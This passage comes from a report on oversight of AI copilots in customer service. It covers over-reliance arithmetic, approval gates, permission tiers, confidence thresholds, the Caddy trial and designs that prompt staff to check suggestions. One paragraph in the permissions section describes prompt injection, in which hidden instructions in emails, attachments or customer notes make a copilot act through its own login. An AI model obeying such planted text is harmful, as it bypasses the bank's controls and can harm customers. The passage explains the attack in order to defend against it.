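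If he accepts a wrong suggestion, the customer gets a wrong answer. This happens in e × a_w of all cases. He sets aside the remaining wrong suggestions, e × (1 − a_w), and also some right ones, (1 − e) × (1 − a_r). He then works those cases out for himself and gets a share h of them wrong. Adding the two sources of error gives:

final error = e × a_w + [e × (1 − a_w) + (1 − e) × (1 − a_r)] × h

Suppose the copilot is wrong in 5% of cases, service agents working alone would be wrong in 8%, and agents accept 90% of the copilot's correct suggestions. In 1,000 calls, the copilot gives 50 wrong suggestions and 950 correct ones, and the agents reject 95 of the correct ones.

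If a_w is 40%, agents accept 20 of the wrong suggestions and reject 30. They work out 125 cases on their own, including those 30, and get ten wrong. Together that makes 30 wrong answers, or 3.0%, which is a lower error rate than either the copilot or the agents would have alone.

With an a_w of 90%, the agents accept 45 wrong suggestions and reject five. In all, they work out 100 cases themselves and get eight wrong, which brings the total to 53 mistakes, or 5.3%. The bank would have made only 50 mistakes by passing on the copilot's answers unchecked. Because these agents accept nine suggestions in ten whether right or wrong, their overall error rate is a weighted average of the copilot's 5% and their own 8% (90% of 5% plus 10% of 8%). Any team that cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones will have an error rate between the copilot's and the one it would have working alone.

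On these figures, agents give fewer wrong answers than the copilot alone if a_w is below about 83%. At the physicians' rate of 67%, there would be 42 wrong answers in 1,000 calls instead of the copilot's 50, so even weak checking can reduce errors.

As the copilot improves, agents must catch a larger share of its errors to avoid adding more mistakes than they remove. If it were wrong in only 1% of cases and agents still rejected a tenth of its correct suggestions, that share would be more than 86%. This arithmetic gives some support to Bainbridge's argument that companies ask people to check machines that outperform them.

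The formula also depends on the agent investigating the case properly after rejecting a suggestion. If he instead does the opposite of what the card recommends, every correct suggestion he rejects leads to a wrong answer. At an a_w of 40%, the 1,000 calls would then end in 115 wrong answers, 95 of them from overriding a correct card.

### When the same case fools both

The calculation uses a single h for every case, so an agent who distrusts a wrong card has a 92% chance of getting the case right. That figure is too high, because the cases that mislead a copilot are often hard for people too, and the agent and the copilot may have learned from the same outdated article.

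To see how much this matters, let h_w be the agents' own error rate on the cases that the copilot gets wrong. The table keeps their overall error rate at 8% and changes only how many of their errors fall on those cases.

| a_w | Final error if h_w is 8% | If h_w is 50% | If h_w is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| 67% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

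In the last column, vigilance doesn't help. Suppose the bank never told its staff about Monday's exception. An agent who distrusts the "not eligible" card and relies on his memory will apply the old rule and refuse the customer anyway. He needs a better source than his memory, and measuring a_w would not show that he lacks one.

Estimating h_w requires people to work on the same cases without the tool. Sánchez describes a small experiment that did this with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. The typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when working alone, but only 39% with the AI's prompts. The missed cancers are omission errors, since the AI had flagged nothing and the readers relaxed.

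So the readers' error rate was about 29% alone (h_w) and 61% with the AI. If readers who weren't swayed by the AI did as well as they would have alone, then a_w + (1 − a_w) × 0.29 = 0.61, which gives an a_w of about 45%. This estimate is rough because it uses medians from ten people and a set of scans that the researchers deliberately filled with difficult cases. Unlike the 67% from primary care, it separates the errors the AI caused from those the readers would have made anyway.

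*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, makes the separation case by case. It counts automation bias only when a participant's own estimate was right, the AI's was wrong and the participant's final answer was wrong. The researchers divide that count by all AI-assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right, so their rate will be much lower than an a_w calculated from the same data. If 5% of suggestions were wrong and participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in half of those cases, the reported rate would be 2.5%.

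### From clinics and hotlines to service agents

The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to a contact centre because they range too widely and the studies differ in both participants and tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identifies nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work, while many of the nine used online workers with little at stake. This suggests that experienced service agents should do better than Beck and colleagues' participants. But the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were also experts doing a task from their own job, and they missed two-thirds of the errors.

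The difference between slips and rule errors is more likely to carry over, because it depends on what a person has to do to find the mistake. A service agent can see that a card gives the wrong surname or a balance that doesn't match the account, but he can notice a missing exception only if he knows the policy or opens it. If a bank tests its staff only with obvious slips, its a_w will look better than it really is.

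Like service agents, the call workers in Allegheny County had the advantage of having spoken to the person concerned. They could judge a child's risk partly from what the caller told them, but the service agent in the hardship call needs to know about both the customer's reduced hours and the new exception. She can tell him about her hours, but probably not about the exception, so their conversation will protect her only if the bank has told him about it.

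The low use of drafts in hospitals may carry over to email and chat, where an employee can close a draft and write their own reply. It is a weaker guide to phone calls, where an agent who ignores the copilot's suggestion must find the answer another way while listening to a waiting customer. The working conditions that sceptics describe make that harder.

Neither of the two large studies of live customer service measured a_w. Ni and colleagues came closest, by comparing how often Alibaba's agents used matching and mismatched suggestions. The agents used 19% of the mismatched ones. If that is a rough stand-in for a_w, they over-relied much less than the physicians. But they used matching suggestions almost as rarely, so the low rate is little evidence that they spotted the wrong ones.

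## Technical limits that reserve decisions for people

Almost every physician in the simulation by Biro and colleagues sent at least one faulty reply, although all of them were free to change the drafts. A bank can't assume that its service agents would do much better on a busy day. But it can build limits into its software that apply even when an agent barely glances at a suggestion. For example, it can deny the copilot permission to change a customer's account, or hide suggestions that are too likely to be wrong.

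### Inform, recommend, commit

Carter's distinction between outputs that inform, recommend and commit can also serve as a set of permissions. An output commits the organisation if it changes money, identity, policy or a legal position, for instance by issuing a refund or reclassifying a complaint. In the hardship call, the bank could set the tiers like this:

| Tier | What the copilot does | What the bank's systems enforce |
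|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows the loan record and the deferral policy | The copilot can read records but not change them |
| Recommend | Shows "eligible" or "not eligible" | Still read-only, and no card appears without a current source |
| Commit | Prepares a change to the loan | The loan system makes the change only after an authorised person approves it |

The limits have to be in the system that carries out the action, because a limit on the screen is easy to bypass. Suppose the bank hides the "grant deferral" button from junior staff, but the copilot's own login can still grant deferrals. Anyone who can get the copilot to use that login can then bypass the limit, and customers can do this through text they write. Carter describes how an email, an attachment or a note on the customer's record can contain hidden instructions that a language model follows as if they came from its developers,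 an attack known as prompt injection. She reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does not expect anyone to eliminate such attacks and advises organisations to limit the damage.

Telling the model never to grant a deferral without approval is weak protection, since the instruction is more text for it to process. If the copilot's login has no permission to change loans, the loan system will reject any change it attempts, whatever the model has written. Salesforce's read-only filter for database queries is a small version of this. Carter recommends writing the organisation's policies into software in the same way, so that a refund above the limit is blocked until someone with the right authority intervenes, instead of only producing a warning.

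The bank also has to sort outputs by how they affect the customer. Carter puts drafted replies in the lowest tier. That is fine for a greeting, but it would exempt a drafted refusal from the stricter rules.

Refusals are harder to control. When the service agent tells the customer she isn't eligible, nothing changes in the loan system, so a control on changes doesn't catch the refusal. Her next payment falls due as usual. To control refusals, the bank would have to treat them as actions too. Its software could open a case whenever a customer asks for a deferral and keep it open until an authorised person records a decision and a reason. The service agent could still say "no" on the phone, but someone else would review the request before the refusal became final. This would take staff time for every refusal, including the correct ones.

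### Approving one exact action

An approval gate stops the system until a named person has approved a specific answer or action. How much it protects the customer depends on what the person approves. If a service agent clicks "OK to proceed" at the start of a call, that approval could cover almost anything the software does afterwards.

A stricter gate ties the approval to one action. Suppose the copilot has the bank's new policy and prepares a deferral of the customer's next two payments. The software writes a request with her name, the loan, the two payments, the total amount and the reason, and locks those details. A person with authority to grant deferrals reads and approves the request. Just before making the change, the loan system compares it with the approved request. It goes ahead only if every detail matches, the approver has the necessary authority and nobody has already used that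 approval. If the copilot has since changed two payments to three, the comparison fails and the person has to approve the new version.

Programmers already use parts of this design. On GitHub, a site where they store and review code, an approval lapses if someone changes the code after a reviewer accepts it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval*, part of the documentation for software it uses to test AI models, describes approval rules that can cover a command with one particular value and exclude the same command with anything added. Quarkus' *Human-in-the-Loop Pattern*, a programming tutorial, uses the example of an invented company whose AI agents decide what to do with damaged cars. The agents decide alone in the first version, and the next adds a pause so that a person has to approve decisions about valuable cars.

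A gate doesn't necessarily require a human, though. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces that the company's AI reviewer can approve code changes. The feature is off by default, but once a company turns it on, the AI's approval counts toward the number a change needs. A bank that wants a person to approve each deferral should specify this in the rule and restrict who can change the rule.

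The approver also needs to see what the action will do. Carter warns that software can write to the wrong field or start the wrong process and still report success. The approver has a chance to notice such an error if the request is worded "next payment due 1 December instead of 1 October", but not if it is worded "run deferral process".

Even a well-designed gate can guarantee only that a particular person approved a particular action, not that they thought about it. If an approver accepts 90% of the wrong requests deferred to them, the gate stops only 10%, even though the approver's name is on every request that gets through.

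### Approved sources and their dates

A bank can also restrict the copilot to sources that its own staff have checked. The British government did this with GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions about government services. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the technology department's official record of the system, the chatbot is designed to use only GOV.UK content, and its instructions tell the language model to ignore what it learned in training. The developers can limit the search to GOV.UK content because they choose which pages it covers, but the model may still fill a gap from its training despite the instruction.

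Good sources don't guarantee good answers either. *Government launches AI chatbot*, a review by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that GOV.UK Chat draws on more than 80,000 pages and scored 90% for accuracy in its final testing. When a user asks whether people start paying income tax when they earn £12,570 a year, the chatbot's answer is no. This is correct, because tax starts one penny above that amount, but Which? notes that the answer could mislead someone trying to work out when deductions begin. Each point in an answer links to the page it came from, so users can check it.

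Links to source guidance help most when the reader knows enough to use them. In a three-month experiment at England's Department for Education, the digital agency dxw built assistants for a central team that answers regional officers' questions about policy guidance. The team's experts first judged the answers to old queries, then used an improved assistant on new ones for a fortnight. According to dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), the assistant couldn't answer questions that depended on local circumstances, but it helped experts who knew those circumstances find the relevant part of the national guidance. Links to specific sections suited the experts, but the generalists who had asked the questions needed plainer answers. dxw builds such systems for clients, and its account gives no error rates.

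In the hardship call, the service agent knows the local circumstances because the customer has told him about her hours. But the copilot's card is wrong that week because it relies on last week's article, which is still an approved source. The card cites the article correctly, so following the link would only take him to the old policy.

The bank also needs a control on dates. Carter recommends that companies manage changes to the knowledge base like software releases, with version numbers, approvals, effective dates and a way to reverse a bad update. When the policy team approves the new exception, the system could require an end date for the old article. From Monday the copilot's search would exclude that article, even if nobody finished writing the new one until Friday. Until then, the copilot would find no current policy and show no answer, so the service agent would have to ask someone.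 This is slower, but the customer is more likely to get a correct answer than if the copilot presented the old rule as current.

### When the copilot should stay silent

Carter also wants copilots to be able to say that they aren't sure or that their sources conflict. However, leaving a question unanswered always has a downside. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that the chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope, leaving about one in eight unanswered. That figure doesn't measure whether the chatbot left the right questions unanswered. Whether a copilot offers a suggestion should depend on how likely the suggestion is to be right, how the service agent will respond to it and how much harm a mistake would do.

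Let p now stand for the probability that a particular suggestion is right. B is the benefit if the agent accepts a right suggestion, and H is the harm if he accepts a wrong one. Both compare the result with what the agent would have done without the card. If rejected suggestions cost nothing, then showing the card brings an expected benefit of p × a_r × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × a_w × H. The copilot should show it only if

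p × a_r × B > (1 − p) × a_w × H

Collecting the terms in p gives the lowest probability at which the card is worth showing:

p > (a_w × H) ÷ (a_w × H + a_r × B)

Suppose agents accept 90% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, and B is 1. If a wrong refusal does 50 times as much harm as a right suggestion does good, H is 50 and the threshold is 20 ÷ 20.9, or about 96%. For a minor matter where H is only 2, the threshold is 0.8 ÷ 1.7, or about 47%. A single cut-off for every card would therefore let through dangerous suggestions or hide useful ones.

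The threshold also depends on how well agents catch mistakes. This table keeps a_r at 90% and B at 1:

| Over-reliance rate, a_w | Threshold if H is 2 | Threshold if H is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 85% |
| 40% | 47% | 96% |
| 67% | 60% | 97% |
| 90% | 67% | 98% |

The 18% in the first row shows a weakness in the rule. A copilot that followed it could show minor suggestions that were wrong four times in five, and agents would soon stop reading them. The rule doesn't account for the time agents spend reading a wrong suggestion or the trust they lose in the copilot.

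Because a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, the bank can set a higher confidence threshold for showing "not eligible" than for showing "eligible" on the same request. At 80% confidence, the copilot might reasonably show "eligible" but withhold "not eligible". When it withholds the verdict, it could show the agent the policy and suggest asking about the customer's income. But agents would probably learn that a missing verdict usually means "no", so the bank should withhold some favourable verdicts too.

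#### If the confidence score is wrong

All of this assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about 97% of the suggestions the software rates at 97% are right. The score on Salesforce's sales card wouldn't work as p, since it appears to measure whether the customer asked a product question. A language model's own estimate of its confidence needs testing before anyone relies on it.

With H at 50, accepting a wrong suggestion does 50 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. If 1,000 suggestions are rated at 97% and the rating is accurate, agents accept 873 of the 970 right ones and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The benefit is 873 and the harm is 600, so showing the cards is worthwhile. But if only 90% of the suggestions are right, agents accept 810 right ones and 40 wrong ones, for a benefit of 810 and a harm of 2,000. Being overconfident by seven percentage points turns a net gain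 of 273 into a net loss of 1,190. If the scores are too low instead, the copilot withholds suggestions that would have helped agents.

To test calibration, the bank needs someone to check suggestions against the correct policy. A random sample of 100 cards would estimate accuracy with a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is too rough when the threshold is 96%. With 1,000 cards, the margin is a little over one point. The bank should check refusals separately, because a copilot can be calibrated on average but overconfident about the cases that matter most.

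Calibration can also fail overnight. If "not eligible" cards were right 97% of the time last month and the rule behind some of them changes on Monday, the software may keep giving them the same score. The old article states its rule clearly, so nothing in the text would lower the copilot's confidence, and the display rule can't make up for an outdated source.

The bank also cannot assume that agents will behave the same once the copilot hides its weaker suggestions. Dell'Acqua's argument about very good algorithms suggests that agents who see only high-confidence cards may check them less. For the 1,000 suggestions that really are right 97% of the time, if a_w rises from 40% to 90%, the harm rises from 600 to 1,350 and the cards are no longer worth showing. The bank would have to measure a_w again after introducing the rule and adjust the threshold.

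### Compliance prompts and the calls they miss

A compliance prompt can protect a customer when the agent forgets a duty. If the copilot had displayed "Ask whether income has changed" as soon as the customer asked for a deferral, the agent might have looked for an exception. But prompts can also lead to omission errors if agents stop asking when no prompt appears.

Whether a prompt helps overall depends on how often it appears when it should. Suppose a bank's service agents, without prompts, ask about income in 800 of every 1,000 calls where they should. After prompting software is introduced, they ask in 95% of these calls when the prompt appears but only 30% when it doesn't. If the software recognises 90% of these calls, agents ask in 885 of them, up from 800. If it recognises only 70%, they ask in 755, and the bank would have done better without the software.

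Even in the successful version, most of the remaining omissions affect the 10% of customers the software missed. These could be people who describe their problem in unusual words. One customer says her income has fallen, and another says "they've put me on three days". If the prompt responds only to the first, the second may get worse service than she did before.

When a duty applies to every deferral request, the bank need not rely on software to detect when it arises. The form could require the agent to record the customer's answer about her income before he can enter a decision. An inattentive agent might still fill in the field without asking, but a phrase missed by the software would no longer lead him to skip it.

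Carter warns that a copilot that paraphrases a policy or softens a mandatory disclosure is rewriting the rules. It is safer to insert the approved text exactly as the compliance team wrote it and use the language model only for the sentences around it.

### Recording suggestions, edits and outcomes

A log can help the bank find a mistake before it does lasting harm, though it doesn't stop the mistake during the call. If the log links each suggestion to its source, the agent's edits and the outcome, as Carter recommends, the bank can list every call in which a card cited the outdated article and the customer was refused, and someone can reopen those cases.

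Records of edits are an unreliable measure of how accurate AI drafts are. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes two pilots in which a British debt-advice charity used AI to draft more than 500 letters summarising its advice to clients. Over 45% were ready to send without changes, and another 47% needed only two or three minutes of editing. This is good evidence that the drafts saved work, but an adviser who overlooks a wrong repayment date also leaves the letter unchanged, so the 45% may include some errors. An edit can also correct a serious mistake or just replace a stiff phrase. A bank that wants to learn from edits should record the reason for each one that changes a fact or an outcome.

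Logs also need to last long enough for customers to discover mistakes. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat logs are kept for 12 months. A customer who believes a refusal is correct may not learn of the exception until after that, when the record of what the copilot showed has gone.

The bank can also use its logs to test changes in advance. Carter recommends replaying past conversations whenever a company changes the model, its instructions or the knowledge base. Before Monday, the bank could have run last month's deferral requests through the copilot and checked the results for customers with missed payments and lower incomes. If the copilot still labelled them "not eligible", the bank would have found the problem before any customer called.

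### Caddy

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales that helps people with problems such as benefits, debt and housing, has used one of the strictest designs. Originally, a supervisor had to approve every answer from its copilot, Caddy, before the service agents, whom the charity calls advisers, could see it.

Staff at the Citizens Advice branch that covers Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed Caddy, an AI assistant, with the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI). UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* reports that Caddy started at two centres in Greater Manchester. Before Caddy, trainee advisers messaged a supervisor about difficult cases, but there were too few experienced supervisors to keep up with the questions, so clients had to wait.

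With Caddy, the adviser types a question about the client's problem. The software searches GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections or context, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. As *Introducing Caddy* explains, the adviser sees only approved answers. If the supervisor rejects a draft, the adviser gets the supervisor's comments instead. The adviser explains the answer to the client, who never uses the software.

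This gate applies to information, so it covers the case that a gate on account changes misses. If the bank in the hardship call used this design, the "not eligible" card would go to a supervisor first. The service agent would see it only if she approved it, so he couldn't read out an unapproved refusal by mistake. But to catch the error, the supervisor would have to know about the new exception, and she would see only what the agent had typed. If he had left out the customer's reduced hours, she might approve the refusal.

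#### The trial

i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, an account of a 2025 talk by Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice, describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that advisers used Caddy in more than 1,000 calls and that i.AI compared them with a control group. The published summaries omit how many advisers took part and whether i.AI randomised individuals or whole offices. The second point matters because, according to *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), people in the control groups of some of its trials had borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool. Randomising whole teams makes this less likely.

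Supervisors passed 80% of Caddy's answers to advisers without revising them. Advisers with Caddy were about twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. i.AI's summary page, *Caddy*, presents the last figure as a difference in how often advisers resolved problems, but UKAuthority's report makes clear that it is based on what advisers said. An adviser who receives a wrong answer that a supervisor has approved might feel just as confident as one who receives a right answer.

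Reports differ on the time saved. i.AI says that Caddy halved response times. Stanford reports a fall from ten minutes to four, a 60% reduction. *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (Baker, 2025) reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. In both of the last two accounts, the supervised answer took about four minutes. GOV.UK Chat, which has no supervisor, takes 10.7 seconds on average, so most of Caddy's four minutes was probably spent waiting for the supervisor to get to the answer and read it. Clients still got answers sooner than before, even with a second person checking each one.

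#### What the 80% measured

i.AI found that supervisors approved 80% of Caddy's answers unchanged. Stanford interprets this as an accuracy rate, meaning that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten. But the figure again measures adherence, this time by supervisors instead of agents, and it doesn't measure how many mistakes the supervisors missed.

If Caddy produced 1,000 answers and 800 were right, perfect supervisors would approve only those 800. Supervisors who accepted 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would approve 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones. Both groups would have an approval rate of 80%, but one in ten of the answers approved by the second group would be wrong. i.AI published no count of wrong approvals, so the trial results don't show which group its supervisors resembled.

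In the trial, supervisors at the gate changed or rejected one in five of Caddy's answers, which advisers would otherwise have received as written. Some of those answers were incomplete. Pearson's team traced problems to vague questions from advisers and to Caddy being restricted to two approved websites, which didn't cover every specialised benefit or debt case. The team considered adding more sources.

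Measuring the errors that reviewers miss requires a blind test. Britain's Department for Transport used two tests to evaluate a tool that sorts responses to public consultations. In a blind test, it compared the tool's results with those of people who had analysed the responses separately. In a live pilot, reviewers saw the tool's analysis first and amended it, and the researchers compared the original with the amended version. Caddy's 80% comes from the second kind of test. A supervisor who has just read a fluent answer may not notice what it leaves out, so such figures can make the software look more accurate than it is. To test Caddy blind, a second supervisor could use the guidance to answer a sample of old questions without seeing Caddy's drafts, and a third could compare the answers with the drafts.

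i.AI has examined the accuracy of another system more closely. For a project called Medguard, experts reviewed 277 cases in which AI had checked patients' prescriptions using real health-service data. According to *Building better frontline services*, the AI found every known prescribing problem, yet it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. It mainly failed to reason about the individual patient's circumstances. A reviewer who checked only whether it had spotted the known problem would have thought it almost perfect.

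#### From every answer to some answers

Caddy was meant to reduce supervisors' workload, but they now had to approve everything it wrote. Some advisers asked to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases, and the team began to explore this for experienced staff. This change would save time, but Caddy would work like an ordinary copilot, with no second person to catch errors the adviser missed.

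At an event for Scottish charities, someone asked Pearson whether the supervisor's check was unnecessary and the money would be better spent on training. In his reply, published in SCVO's *Building Caddy*, he called the check a crucial safeguard but said the team planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. When asked how Caddy fits with the accreditation that immigration advisers need, he cited the same check, because an accredited supervisor validates every answer.

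Stanford's account describes a plan to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor, and perhaps later to add a chatbot for clients. Supervisors would check each stored answer only once. Like Minerva CQ's cached answers, these could go out of date, so they would need expiry dates too. The team would also have to make sure that a new client's circumstances matched the stored question.

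Caddy has since spread to more than 40 local offices, with over 70 on the waiting list, and i.AI reports that 90% of advisers approve of it. *Building better frontline services* now describes a tool that sends answers for human checks "when needed", but doesn't explain who or what decides that. If the adviser decides, she has to notice that something might be wrong. If the software decides based on its own confidence, an outdated rule that it states with certainty could reach the client without a supervisor seeing it.

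## Ways to make service agents check before they accept

In Caddy's original design, a supervisor approved every answer before the adviser saw it. Without a supervisor, the service agent is the last person who can catch a copilot's mistake before the customer hears it. Researchers have tried several ways to make people check an AI's answers more carefully, with mixed results. In Raees and Papangelis's review, seven papers reported more appropriate reliance on AI after such a measure, five reported less, and six reported no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 papers tested novices, who may react differently from someone who handles deferral requests every day.

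### Thinking before the suggestion appears

Cognitive forcing means adding steps to an interface that make people think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" can interrupt a doctor's first guess. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They argued that people rarely study each suggestion and instead act on a general view of how good the software is.

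Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they either gave their own answer first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

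| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing cut the over-reliance rate by a quarter, and the three forcing designs did about equally well. But people with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the published averages suggest that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on meals that the AI got right. Forcing could still be worthwhile for a bank that mainly wants to avoid wrongful refusals.

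Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers that were fully correct, including the replacement ingredient, rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

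Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The measures worked least well for people who dislike mental effort. Another study it cites tested partial solutions, which leave the user to work out the rest. People accepted fewer wrong answers with a partial solution than with no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still.

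The type of question also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written drafts along with the AI's plan for writing them. Before judging a draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to answer a what-if question about how changing a step would affect the result, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both may have been no better than doing neither. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful than looking for assumptions, so staff given the choice might pick the less effective measure.

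#### Which designs suit a live call

A service agent could record his own answer by tapping "eligible", "not eligible" or "not sure" before the copilot's answer appears. This would take a few seconds and would also give him regular practice at applying the policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) mentions a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided within three months of starting to use AI. But the report also points out that people often hand work to AI because it is convenient, so making them do it themselves gives up some of the benefit. This is a reason to ask for a first answer only when the decision is important.

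A 30-second delay is harder to use. On the phone it leaves a silence, unless the agent uses it to ask the customer a question. In chat, an agent with three conversations open will probably spend it on another customer. A button that reveals the suggestion takes almost no time, but an agent in a hurry may press it without thinking.

None of these designs gives the agent knowledge he lacks. If he remembers only the old deferral rule, he will tap "not eligible", and the copilot's card will then show the same wrong answer. If he has heard about Monday's exception, he will tap "eligible" and see a different answer on the card, which gives him a reason to open the policy.

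### Explanations and confidence scores

Agents who can see why a copilot recommends a refusal might notice when its reasoning is wrong. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes a test of a version of this idea by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues at the University of Texas. An AI guessed from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override it. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words about the job, while others saw explanations that highlighted words related to gender. Those who saw the gender-related words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, but their overrides were no more accurate. Neither type of explanation improved accuracy compared with having none.

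The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in Britain, has published a much larger experiment. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 British adults, who were consumers rather than bank staff, to judge credit decisions as if they were the applicants. Each participant chose whether to accept or challenge each of five decisions, three of which were wrongful refusals. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation.

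| What the explanation showed | Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | Challenged one that relied on a single factor | Challenged one that ignored a relevant fact | Confident they could challenge decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Only the factors it used, and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| A combination of the two | 94% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
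| The combination, plus the exact rule | 92% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Participants who saw more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but missed more of its faulty reasoning. In one type of wrongful refusal, the algorithm had not taken into account the applicant's income of £280,000 a year. Only 31% of people who saw the exact rule challenged this refusal, compared with 51% of those who saw only a list of the available data. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, rather than whether the rule was sensible.

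A service agent could make the same mistake with the hardship card. If the card reads "Rule: no deferral after a missed payment. Missed payment: yes", the conclusion follows from the rule. A list of everything the bank knows about the customer, including facts the copilot did not use, might prompt the agent to ask why her income does not matter.

The FCA experiment is a limited guide to copilots. Every participant received some explanation, so we can't tell whether they would have done better with none. The researchers used a simplified model of who would miss payments to decide which refusals were wrong. Participants also had to judge creditworthiness for themselves, whereas an agent can look up a definite answer in the deferral policy.

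Explanations can help if they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An agent can read the relevant policy sentence, quoted with its date, in a few seconds, while a link to a 12-page policy saves little work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while sources helped them accept right ones and reject wrong ones. In the hardship call, though, quoting last week's article would only support the wrong answer.

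Confidence scores have a similar weakness. One group in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment saw a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure, and did no better than the group that saw only explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a design that explains alternative answers when confidence is low and only the top answer when confidence is high. If the AI relied on an outdated article, its confidence would probably still be high, so the agent would see only the reasons for refusing.

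### Training on typical errors

A bank could also teach its agents how the copilot tends to fail. For deferrals, training could cover outdated articles, exceptions missing from a summary and facts the customer mentioned too early in the call for the model to use. This training takes time outside calls but doesn't lengthen them. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than earlier training about bias, so training probably works best alongside other measures.

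Seeing errors may make people more reluctant to use a tool without helping them judge its answers. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Lower bids make sense for a less reliable tool, but the experiment didn't test whether people became better at spotting a bad diagram. In a bank, a general drop in trust could reduce a_r as well as a_w.

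Reliance drills could give agents more specific practice with feedback. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that employers occasionally plant a wrong suggestion and see whether the user rejects it, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. In the paper's example, software inserts a small but important mistake into about one in a thousand draft replies to patients. If the doctor tries to send the reply, the software blocks it and immediately points out the mistake. Anyone who keeps missing planted errors could take a course.

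Hunter and colleagues have outlined a trial of the idea with about 150 medical students but report no results. They warn that drills could make employees anxious, lead them to distrust good advice or push them toward AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend debriefing employees after each drill, and running drills in a separate test environment when the real decisions are urgent or hard to reverse.

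Live phone calls are poorly suited to drills because the agent may read the planted error aloud before any software can stop him. A bank could use simulated calls instead, and run live drills only in emails or chats where it can hold the message back. At the rate Hunter and colleagues propose, an agent who sees 50 suggestions a day would meet a planted error about once every 20 working days, which is enough for an occasional reminder but too seldom to judge his performance.

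### Making an override as easy as acceptance

If agents can accept the copilot's suggestion with one click but must write a reason to override it, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Many employers would still want the reason, because unexplained overrides can hide mistakes or fraud.

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, extra work of this kind made participants reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. The researchers had expected this because people who take surveys learn which answers lead to further questions and start to avoid them. If agents reject fewer of a copilot's "not eligible" cards, they can wrongly refuse more customers.

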